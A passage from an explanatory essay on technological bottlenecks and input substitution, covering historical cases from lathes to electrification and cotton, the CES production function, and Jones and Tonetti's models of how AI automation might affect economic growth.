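Inventors could make faster progress by using what they already know. In the model, each new design is independent of the current one, so an inventor with an excellent pump is as likely to propose a terrible pump as a beginner is. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better and that starting from the current design could change their predictions. Suppose instead that each attempt had a constant 10% chance of cutting the cost by 10%. The cost would then fall by about 1% per attempt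 on average, to 37% of its original level after 100 attempts and 13% after 200, and progress would not slow down. Real engineering probably lies between these cases, since a good starting point helps but the easy improvements run out.

Engineers can also remove links between components, for example by agreeing on a standard plug so that either side can change without the other. The model holds the links fixed, so it leaves out this way of lowering d*.

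Physics limits how many links between parts designers can remove. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) draws on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, and their designers can isolate one part from another. In a high-power machine, the parts have to match one another electrically or mechanically to work efficiently, and designers spend much of their effort on side effects. Limits on weight and size also lead them to give one part several functions, which adds links.

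### Do technologies with more interactions improve more slowly?

Basnet and Magee tested the prediction on 27 kinds of technology, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They could find an engineers' chart of which components affect which for only one technology with a known improvement rate, so they used patents instead. After reading 60 patents closely, they chose six words or word stems, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that usually signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. They then counted these words in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology.

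Aircraft, power transmission and flywheels had the highest counts relative to the length of the text, and CT scanners, superconductors and MRI scanners had the lowest. The correlation between a technology's improvement rate and the inverse of its count was 0.56, so the counts account for about 31% of the variation in rates. Repeating the calculation on 20 random sets of 14 technologies always gave a positive correlation, ranging from 0.41 to 0.81.

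This is decent evidence that technologies with more interactions tend to improve more slowly, but it doesn't test the role of bottlenecks. The word counts are a proxy for the average number of interactions in a technology, whereas d* depends on its slowest component. The counts may also reflect something else, such as older industries writing more about known problems.

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, by Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, compares twelve low-carbon technologies. According to IIT Delhi's summary, it argues that their costs fall at different rates because they differ in design complexity and in how much each installation needs customising. Highly complex designs are very difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory, so refining them takes a long time. Malhotra and Schmidt also note that researchers measure complexity in several ways and do not yet understand how the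 measures differ. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, which traces individual inventions in solar power, leaves modelling the interactions between components to future work.

### Improbable steps

*Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, shows that when we see only the successes, the time a step took can be a very poor guide to how unlikely it was to succeed. The argument concerns evolution, where some steps towards intelligent life may have been very improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), calls a step hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. Throwing two sixes in a row takes 42 throws of a die on average, so it is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with three.

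Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gives the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each. All five open in time in only about one try in 10,000, and those rare successes look like this:

| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
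| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

The five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial lock, yet both took about 14 minutes, and about 14 minutes were left at the end.

This happens because a hard step is almost equally likely to be completed at any moment in a short window. If a step takes E hours on average, the chance of completing it within a much shorter time t is about t/E. All timetables for several hard steps that fit in the window are therefore about equally likely, each with a chance proportional to 1/E₁ × 1/E₂ × …. Making a step harder makes success rarer but hardly changes how long each step takes when they all succeed. In those cases, each of the n hard steps takes an average of 1/(n + 1) of the window, and so does the time left over. In the example, the three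 easier locks take about 17 minutes, and the two hardest locks and the spare time share the other 43. Adding a sixth dial to the last lock would make success ten times rarer and leave these averages almost unchanged.

Hanson applied this to the fossil record, where major changes in life on Earth came roughly 0.5 to 2 billion years apart, and estimated seven to nine hard steps. Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright have since proposed that there were none, and that the changes mostly happened once conditions allowed them, such as when there was enough oxygen. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson grants that any single step might have happened that way, but thinks it too great a coincidence that the gaps between steps are similar to each other and to the time Earth will remain habitable. The spacing is weak evidence, though, because the hard-steps model allows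 intervals to vary so widely that a handful of them cannot rule out much.

The result applies to technology only under similar conditions. For example, an investor who studies only start-ups that solved two improbable problems before their money ran out cannot tell much about which problem was harder from how long each took. The record is more informative if it includes failures or if nobody faced a deadline. Repeated success also suggests that a step was easier. Many-celled life evolved dozens of times, while complex cells seem to have arisen only once.

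Hanson's reply also distinguishes steps that need a search from steps that take a fixed time, wait for outside conditions or allow only one try. Doubling the rate of attempts halves the expected length of a search in which each attempt has the same chance of success, as with the molecules in the drug programme, but it doesn't shorten a fixed delay like the rat study. When a step depends on outside conditions, more effort helps only if it changes them. When each project gets a single try, the remaining way to improve the odds is to start more projects.

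## How bottlenecks have moved in the history of technology

The inventors in McNerney and colleagues' model choose components at random, but real engineers can often see which part is holding them back. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought this explained much of the order in which inventions appeared. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg (1969) was replying to economists who had argued that a firm wants to cut its total costs and does not care whether it saves labour, machinery or materials. If they were right, the profit motive would explain why firms invent but not which inventions they pursue.

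Rosenberg agreed that the motive was profit, but firms always want lower costs, so the motive explains little about when an invention appears. He looked instead at parts that have to work together. Someone who connects a good amplifier to a poor loudspeaker soon hears that the loudspeaker needs replacing, and car makers who fitted more powerful engines soon needed better brakes. In what Rosenberg called a *compulsive sequence*, people cannot make full use of an improvement to one part until somebody improves another, which may then expose the weakness of a third. At each stage, he argued, firms work on whatever they regard as the "most restrictive constraint". He was interested in how people notice such a constraint rather than in its shadow price.

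### Cutting tools and lathes

A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Friction heats the tool, and older tool steels lost their hardness above about 350°F (177°C), so heavy cuts in hard metal went no faster than 18 to 22 feet a minute. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, the engineer Frederick W. Taylor and his associates demonstrated a tool steel alloyed with tungsten, chromium and vanadium that stayed hard up to about 1,100°F (593°C). Their lathe took heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute.

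Ordinary lathes could not work at these speeds because they could neither supply the power nor withstand the strain. The power needed for a cut is the force on the tool multiplied by the speed, so cutting 4.5 times as fast with about the same force takes about 4.5 times the power. Over the next ten years, manufacturers made the beds heavier, the belts wider and the feed mechanisms stronger. They also replaced the cone pulley, a crude device for changing speed, with gears that the operator shifted with a lever.

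The gears were useful for much more than the problem that had prompted them. Rosenberg calls this "over-shooting" and notes that the size of a discovery may be unrelated to the size of the problem that started the search.

In milling machines, where the cutter itself rotates, the cutter was the bottleneck instead of the machine. The engineer A. L. De Leeuw found that cutters failed well before the machines reached full power, and the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company designed a new cutter that removed 50% more metal per horsepower. Carbide and ceramic tools later required stronger machines again.

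Rosenberg's thesis fits these cases well. The parts physically depended on each other, and engineers described the problem at the time, for example in "High-Speed Tools and Machines to Fit Them", a paper in the 1910 proceedings of Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers.

Sometimes a bottleneck led one industry to look for a solution that another already had. During the bicycle craze of the 1890s, manufacturers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool, which worked faster than their drills could bore the inside. Drilling caught up when they adopted a type of drill that gunmakers already used for barrels. It had a channel that carried oil to the tip to cool the edge and clear away the chips.

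### Watt's cylinder and other obstacles

In Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder, which then had to heat up again for the next stroke. James Watt saved fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel and keeping the cylinder hot. But this made leaks around the piston a much bigger problem. Newcomen's engines sealed the gap with a layer of water on top of the piston, which would have cooled Watt's cylinder.

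Watt made the cylinder of his first engine from tin, hammered to shape against a block of hardwood, and stuffed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. About ten years passed between his idea for the engine and the first accurate cylinders from the boring mill of John Wilkinson, an ironmaster. Rosenberg dates the engine's commercial success from the use of this mill.

Watt's next obstacle was partly legal. An engine that moves up and down can pump water, but factory machinery needs rotation. The obvious solution was a crank, but James Pickard had recently taken out a patent that might cover it. Watt avoided a possible lawsuit by using a "sun and planet" gear, in which one gearwheel travels around another.

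A new design can also eliminate a delay that nobody can shorten. Early Bessemer converters, the vessels in which steelmakers turned molten iron into steel, wore out their linings after one to three batches. The converter then had to cool until a man could climb inside to repair it, while expensive equipment stood idle. Alexander Holley gave the converter a removable bottom, so steelmakers no longer had to wait for it to cool.

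Constraints can also arrive suddenly from outside. When boiler-makers went on strike at William Fairbairn's works in Manchester, he developed a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy with the machine could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day, which reduced the labour from 48 hours to 3. In the First World War, after a British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile, German chemists perfected a way of making nitrogen compounds from air.

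These shocks are better evidence than the slow changes in machine tools that shortages direct invention, because we know when each shock began and the inventors had not caused it by improving another part. But we hear much less about employers who tried to build a machine in response to a strike and failed.

### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes reached a similar view in his study of electrification, *Networks of Power* (1983). He called a component that has fallen behind the rest of its system a *reverse salient*, after the term for a backward bulge in a military front. In a 1985 interview with American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes said he took the term from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun. He preferred it to "bottleneck", which he found "too rigid, too simple", because a technology advances unevenly along a broad front.

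Which part of a technology is the bottleneck depends on what people want the technology to achieve. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's research on missile guidance. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy, partly because accuracy was the problem it was best at solving. Other laboratories and manufacturers put reliability and cost first, so they could see a different weakness in similar missiles.

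The ship's compass shows how a part that once worked well enough can become a bottleneck as the technology around it improves. During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later installed electric motors, both of which disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns were also firing farther, which magnified aiming errors, since a one-degree error puts a shell about 17 yards off target at 1,000 yards and 175 yards off at 10,000. Elmer Sperry and other inventors got around the magnetic disturbance with the gyrocompass, which finds north from the Earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields.

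### From direct to alternating current

Thomas Edison's early power stations supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which worked well for lamps but poorly for transmission. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Sending 100 kilowatts at 100 volts takes 1,000 amperes, so a line with a resistance of 0.02 ohms wastes 20 kilowatts. At 1,000 volts, the same power takes only 100 amperes, and the line wastes 0.2 kilowatts.

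Thicker wires waste less power, but the cost of copper kept power stations close to their customers. Edison's three-wire system needed less than half as much copper, but long lines were still too expensive. *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks* (Hannah and Eisenhardt, 2016) recounts from Hughes's history that utilities had little use for better generators while they could not deliver the power.

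Electric power systems needed high voltage on the line and low voltage in the home. Transformers provide this for alternating current. A transformer has two coils around an iron core, and a changing current in one coil produces a voltage in the other. If the second coil has a tenth as many turns, it has a tenth of the voltage. A steady direct current produces no voltage in the second coil, so Edison's system could not use transformers. Engineers working with George Westinghouse developed practical transformers. These gave alternating current the advantage over long distances, as an interview published by GE explains.

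Hughes distinguished *conservative* inventions, which correct a reverse salient within a system, from *radical* ones, which start a new system. Edison's three-wire system was conservative, while the switch to alternating current bypassed the bottleneck with a different design. Alternating current had its own weak point, the lack of a good motor, until engineers developed the induction motor that Nikola Tesla patented in 1888.

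In London, the next obstacle was the law. In the early twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. Hughes found that British engineers and equipment were good, but laws dating from 1882 protected local governments' control over electricity. Large systems would have crossed local boundaries, so better generators could not have solved the problem of fragmented supply.

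Direct current has since returned on some long lines, because engineers can now convert it to and from alternating current at high voltage. According to the Niskanen Center's *The science behind direct current power*, US operators have nearly 2,400 miles of such lines and China has more than 7,000. The converter stations are now the expensive part, so direct current usually makes sense only for very long lines or special uses.

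### Vacuum tubes and batteries

The magnetic compass worked less well when ships changed. A part can also become a bottleneck while working as well as before, because people start to need more from it. Suppose a vacuum tube, an electronic switch and amplifier in a glass bulb, fails on average once in 20,000 hours. A radio with five tubes then runs for about 4,000 hours between failures, but a computer with 10,000 tubes runs for only about two hours.

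In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) describe vacuum tubes as bulky, fragile and slow, and credit the transistor with removing an obstacle to computers, long-distance telephones and amplifiers at once. As engineers put more transistors into each machine, the wiring between them became the next bottleneck. Integrated circuits eased this by putting the components and their connections on one piece of silicon.

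Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar account of rechargeable batteries. Before the 1970s, the best kind was the lead-acid battery, which stored little energy for its weight, charged slowly and gave off explosive hydrogen. Nickel-based batteries made the first commercially successful hybrid car possible, the Toyota Prius of 1997, but its petrol engine still provided most of the power. Lithium-ion cells, invented in 1973 and refined in the 1980s, eventually made it practical to mass-produce fully electric cars. At typical energy densities, storing 60 kilowatt-hours takes about 1.7 tonnes of lead-acid cells, 0.8 tonnes of nickel-metal hydride cells or 0.3 tonnes of lithium-ion cells.

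Better batteries moved some of the difficulty to charging, since even a long-range electric car needs somewhere to recharge on a long journey. They also had uses that few people had expected, such as powering drones that inspect buildings. A 1973 forecast that counted only the known uses of a better battery would have undervalued the research.

### The cotton story

The most famous example of one solved bottleneck creating another comes from the English cotton industry. In 1733, John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. In the usual account, weavers then needed more yarn than hand spinners could supply. This led to James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule, which produced more yarn than hand weavers could use. Edmund Cartwright responded with a power loom in 1785, and Richard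 Roberts made power looms commercially practical in 1822.

Rosenberg repeats the story in brief, but O'Brien, in *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production*, finds that its first half fits the evidence badly. The historian Thomas Ellison wrote in 1886 that the shuttle had doubled a weaver's output. O'Brien puts the gain at 30% for broadcloth, reached only after further development, and 10% to 17% for narrower and fancy cloths. Weavers who make 10% to 17% more cloth need only about that much more yarn. The shuttle was also rarely used in the cotton industry before mid-century, and for years its main advantage seems to have been smoother cloth.

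O'Brien also found that the share of recorded textile inventions meant to save labour in preparing fibres and spinning fell from 46% in 1720–33 to 23% in 1734–53. If the shuttle had made yarn scarce, more inventors should have turned to spinning. Kay had developed a machine for spinning and dressing worsted thread three years before he patented the shuttle, so a shortage caused by the shuttle is unlikely to have prompted that work.

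The figures come from patents and submissions to the Society of Arts, which miss many inventions, and a share can fall even while the number of inventions rises. Still, the figures don't support the usual account. *Inventive Activity in the British Textile Industry, 1700–1800*, an earlier paper by Griffiths, Hunt and O'Brien (1992), also places the main change later, dating the change in invention that sped up productivity growth to the 1790s, about sixty years after the shuttle.

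Historians also disagree about spinners' wages, which might settle whether spinners were scarce. Robert Allen argues that high wages, including those of spinners, encouraged mechanisation. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, dispute this with the first long-run series of hand spinners' wages in Britain. Allen replies that their figures rely too much on part-time and low-quality workers.

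The second half of the story fits better. According to his daughter, Cartwright met some Manchester manufacturers at an inn in Matlock in 1784, and one of them warned that Arkwright's machines would soon make more yarn than weavers could use. Cartwright proposed mechanising weaving as well, and he patented a loom the following April. If her account is accurate, people anticipated this bottleneck. A commercially successful loom still took another 37 years.

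Many inventors kept improving spinning after it no longer lagged behind the other steps in making cloth. Inventions for making yarn surged after Arkwright's 1775 patent for carding and spinning. O'Brien finds no similar focus on weaving or finishing cloth once the new spinning machines had spread. One likely reason is that a breakthrough makes many related improvements easier, and these can attract more effort than a harder problem elsewhere.

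### A test on personal computers

Ethiraj (2007), in *Allocation of inventive effort in complex product systems*, tested the theory more systematically. Ethiraj used reviews in technical journals to identify which components were holding back the personal computer between 1981 and 1998. He then tried to predict how inventive effort would shift in the following period. The results strongly supported three predictions:

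- A component that becomes a constraint attracts more research and development.
- Firms that make components with slack have a strong incentive to work on the constraint.
- This incentive grows with the amount those firms have already invested in their own components.

Firms that make slack components have a reason to go beyond what they do best, because their products become more useful when the bottleneck eases. Suppose a processor can handle 100 units of data a second but the rest of the computer supplies only 40. Doubling the processor's speed would not help the customer, and the more its maker has spent on speed, the more it stands to gain from a better supply of data. Hannah and Eisenhardt report that Intel was in this position. One manager told researchers that "you can't sell faster processors if you don't have data to operate on".

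Ethiraj's study is better evidence for Rosenberg's thesis than any of the single cases. The reviews came before the shift in effort, so the prediction could have failed. But the reviews are not entirely independent evidence, because reviewers may have heard from manufacturers what engineers were already planning to fix. Personal computers are also a favourable case, because their standard connections make it easier to improve one component at a time and customers can easily compare the results.

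### Does effort at a bottleneck pay best?

Ethiraj's results show where effort went, but not where it achieved the most. In armour, a great deal of effort achieved little. Sixteenth-century armourers tried to keep up with firearms by making heavier suits, and one made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the mid-seventeenth century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. Protection was the right problem to work on, but nobody could make armour that was both strong enough and light enough to wear.

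Even a successful solution may not benefit the people who have to adopt it much. Hannah and Eisenhardt give the example of cinemas, which at first resisted digital projectors because most of the benefits went to film studios and audiences. Solar companies that trained their installers relieved an installation bottleneck but found it harder to bargain with them afterwards. In both cases, the industry as a whole gained more than the firm that had to act.

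Patents can draw firms away from the hardest step. In a theoretical model by Choi and Gerlach (2011), firms develop components that are useful only in combination. A firm that patents an easy component can later demand money from a rival that develops a difficult one. Firms therefore crowd into the easier research, although the product might arrive sooner if some of them started on the difficult component. Rosenberg predicted the opposite. This effect is most likely where different firms own the parts, because a lathe maker who controls the whole machine has no such reason to avoid its weakest part.

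There is little direct evidence on where research is most productive. Ethiraj and Puranam (2004), in *The Distribution of R&D Effort in Systemic Industries*, found that makers of personal computer components got more out of research on their own component if they also did research on the rest of the system. The extra benefit shrank as this wider research grew. This suggests that focusing all research on the bottleneck may be a mistake, because understanding the surrounding parts makes research on the bottleneck more productive. But the study did not compare research on bottleneck components with research on other components.

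### Solved problems and forgotten ones

Rosenberg warned that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". One reason is that historians mostly write about technologies that worked. Suppose half of all bottlenecks are eventually solved, and historians describe nine in ten of the solved ones but only one in ten of the others. Out of 100 bottlenecks, they would describe 45 solved ones and 5 unsolved ones, which would make the success rate look like 90%.

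Some of the missing cases are problems that people noticed but could not solve. Rosenberg suggested that this was common in agriculture, because farmers lacked the training to invent solutions to the problems they saw. Many of these problems went unsolved until there were agricultural colleges and specialists in fields such as genetics and soil chemistry.

Hindsight also affects which part gets called the bottleneck. If we use the word for whatever inventors went on to fix, then they fixed bottlenecks by definition. The cotton story shows how this can happen, since Ellison linked the inventions into a chain of shortages and solutions in 1886, long after the events, and later writers repeated his account.

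A fairer test uses bottlenecks that people identified before knowing whether they would be solved. In the 1985 interview, Hughes named two from his own time, the shortage of software for the Apple Macintosh and the disposal of nuclear waste. Programmers soon wrote more Macintosh software, but four decades later the United States still has no permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel.

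## How far one input can make up for the lack of another

American nuclear power stations can keep running without a permanent repository because they store spent fuel on site, though this is an imperfect substitute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of machine time. If firms then use about 5% less labour for each hour of machine time, σ is 0.5. If they cannot change the proportions, σ is 0, and if they use about 20% less labour, σ is 2.

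### A formula for partial substitution

The standard formula is the *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* (CES) production function. For two inputs with quantities x₁ and x₂, it gives

output = (a·x₁^ρ + (1 − a)·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of the first input. Three simpler rules are special cases:

- When σ is infinite, ρ is 1 and output is a weighted sum. The inputs are perfect substitutes.
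- As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and output approaches x₁^a × x₂^(1−a). In this *Cobb-Douglas* function, 1% more of an input always adds the same percentage to output.
- As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller of x₁ and x₂. This is the minimum rule, for inputs that people need in fixed proportions.

When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and with equal weights output is 2/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂). The additive model of plant growth has the same form, but with a constant as a third term in the denominator.

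Now suppose the weights are equal and there is one unit of a scarce input and ten units of a plentiful one:

| σ | Output | If the scarce input doubles | If the plentiful input doubles | Value of a scarce unit relative to a plentiful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.50 | 6.00 | 10.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 5.24 | 7.49 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 1.90 | 100 |
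| 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 100,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Infinite |

The last column compares the inputs' shadow prices, also called marginal products. With equal weights, their ratio is (x₂/x₁)^(1/σ). At σ = 0.5, an input ten times scarcer than the other is worth 10² = 100 times as much per unit.

How much more a resource is worth at the binding constraint therefore depends on how easily the inputs substitute for each other. Under the minimum rule, more of the plentiful input is worth nothing. At σ = 0.5 it is worth a little, and a buyer should choose the scarce input unless it costs over a hundred times as much. At σ = 2, the plentiful input is the better buy once the scarce one costs more than about three times as much.

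The elasticity also determines each input's share of income. If firms pay each unit its marginal product, then at σ = 0.5 the single scarce unit earns 91% of the income and the ten plentiful units together earn 9%. At σ = 2, the ten plentiful units together earn 76%. An input that becomes more abundant therefore loses income share if σ is below 1 and gains it if σ is above 1, so economists can look for evidence about σ in how income shares change.

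### What a free input can add

How much would output rise if AI made some group of tasks free? Let s be the group's share of total costs. In the CES formula, the group's term makes up a share s of the sum inside the brackets, and everything else makes up 1 − s. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the group's term shrinks towards zero as its quantity grows without limit. The sum falls to 1 − s of its old value, and output rises by the factor

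(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

This is a ceiling on the gain, however good the machines get. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| σ | Free tasks are 2% of costs | A third of costs | Half of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% | +700% |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Doubling the amount of software would bring half of that gain, and a hundredfold increase would bring 99% of it. They also estimate that all the work someone could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, making that work free would raise GDP by 19%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or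 two at least* (2026), Charles Jones also arrived at 19% in a separate article, but for half of all inputs. The formula gives that result with σ at 0.2.

These figures leave out a possibly large gain, because they hold the labour and capital in the other tasks constant. In the imagined economy of think-pieces and buildings, faster writing nearly doubled output even in fixed proportions, because the writers became builders. In the formula the writers sit idle, so there is no gain at σ = 0. If everyone whose work became free could do the remaining work equally well, the remaining tasks would get 1/(1 − s) times as much labour and capital. The exponent would then be −1/(1 − σ), and free remote work would raise GDP by 78% instead of 19%. The gain is probably somewhere in between, since a programmer cannot rewire a house without training.

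Complementarity also makes losses larger than gains. Suppose a task accounts for a tenth of costs and σ is 0.5. Increasing the task's output tenfold raises total output by 10%, while cutting it to a tenth reduces total output by 47%. For this reason, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the harms of AI could arrive before most of the benefits. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system would have to break only one link.

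### Weak links in theories of growth

Economists call a task like this a *weak link*, because abundance elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall in it. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, a product works only if every task goes right, so the tasks' chances of success multiply. If a product needs ten tasks and each has a 90% chance of going right, the product works only 35% of the time. Perfecting nine of the tasks raises this to 90%, and only work on the tenth can raise it further.

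William Baumol described a related problem in the 1960s, now known as *Baumol's cost disease*. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half cut hair, and people want the two in fixed proportions. Productivity in making goods grows by 4% a year, while barbers never get faster. At first the economy grows by 2% a year. After 50 years, a worker can make seven times as many goods, but 88% of workers are barbers, so improvements in making goods have less effect on the total and growth has fallen to about 0.5% a year.

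Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks while people do the rest. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, the remaining tasks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones and Liu later allowed the machines to improve as well. Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital, while better machines lower it. These effects can cancel out, so steady growth is possible even when automation is far from complete.

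### How much automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti built on these models to estimate what automation has contributed since 1950. In their model, output requires a fixed set of tasks, with σ = 0.3 between them. Within a task, a person and a machine are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only after the switch, as machines improve faster than people.

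The result is an equation for growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline is human improvement at the tasks people still do, plus everything else, such as better products. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At those limits, the baseline plus capital's share times the gap between machines and people is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches TFP growth.

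ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed the essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. These estimates put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

They then estimated that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while the existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and improving them further would have added almost nothing.

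The estimate of 87% depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean productivity had fallen. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times, but this will not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

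### Two scenarios for AI

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms spend part of their output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in production and research, which raises output and pays for more research.

In the scenario that continues historical patterns, this feedback is slow. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. (Jones and Tonetti put this gain at 19% in an earlier version, from January 2026.) Whether machines eventually take over every task makes almost no difference for the first 75 years.

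In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can reach infinite income, so something outside the model, such as energy or land, would have to become scarce first. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

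Both scenarios use the same σ but differ in how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti regard them as extremes and expect something in between.

### What the income from computers shows

Jones and Tonetti support a σ as low as 0.3 by pointing to the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Businesses have far more computing power but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

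The size of the fall, however, suggests a value much closer to 1. If businesses' computing power grew a thousandfold relative to their other inputs while the share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, a CES function with fixed weights implies a σ of about 0.95. With a σ of 0.3, the share would have fallen almost to zero.

Jones and Tonetti's model can still account for the figures, because firms kept giving computers new tasks, which added to the income from computers. σ could then be 0.3 for a fixed set of tasks, with new uses making up for nearly all the income that would otherwise have been lost as computing became cheaper. The falling share therefore supports a σ below 1 but doesn't show how far below. It also comes from a 2024 data release, which was too early to include much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

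Their other evidence comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many studies puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

### Why substitution gets easier with time

Replacing labour can get easier even when tasks cannot replace each other. For example, a factory needs ten tasks in fixed proportions. Four workers do four of them and six machines do the other six, and a worker costs as much as a machine. Machines could do one of the workers' tasks, but it would take one and a half machines, so the factory uses a worker. If wages double and the cost of machines stays the same, machines become the cheaper way to do that task.

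When wages double, the factory can't replace any workers at first because it has no spare machines, so the elasticity between labour and machines is 0. Once it can buy more machines, it automates the fourth worker's task, because the one and a half machines needed now cost less than a worker. It then has 3 workers and 7.5 machines, so the number of workers per machine has fallen from 0.67 to 0.40. This implies an elasticity of about 0.7.

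Given time, workers also retrain, customers switch to products that need less of the scarce input, and inventors develop new methods. Long-run elasticities tend to exceed short-run ones because these options add to the ones people had at first. But when people can cover a shortage from a stockpile, substitution gets harder once the stock runs out.

Estimates of substitution from decades of data reflect decades of building and invention. If AI transformed the economy within a year or two, people's ability to substitute one input for another would be closer to its lower short-run level, unless AI also sped up building and invention.

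### Could automation go much faster?

In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In Jones's updated slides from May 2026, the faster scenario reaches 13%, also in 2040 according to the post. Bayesian Investor thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Past machines needed a separate invention for almost every task, but the new learning systems can apply what they learn on one task to others.

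Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To reduce this to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, twenty times the historical rate. The historical rate is weak evidence against such rapid automation, because it comes from machines built for particular jobs and from data that end between 2017 and 2023. But even once a good robot exists, firms need time to make and install enough of them. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for them in 2005. General-purpose robots in 2030 would be a strong reason to expect faster growth, but not necessarily 30% growth within ten years.

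The blog post also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low σ. The two scenarios contradict this, because they have the same σ but growth in 2040 is close to 10% in one and little more than 2% in the other. The post adds that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. But if energy becomes scarce instead, as the post predicts, σ will determine how far other inputs can make up for the lack of it. The difference from a labour shortage is that people can build power stations and robots much faster than the number of workers grows.

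A different σ would matter most in the long run. In the model, growth eventually explodes if a number called Φ is above 1:

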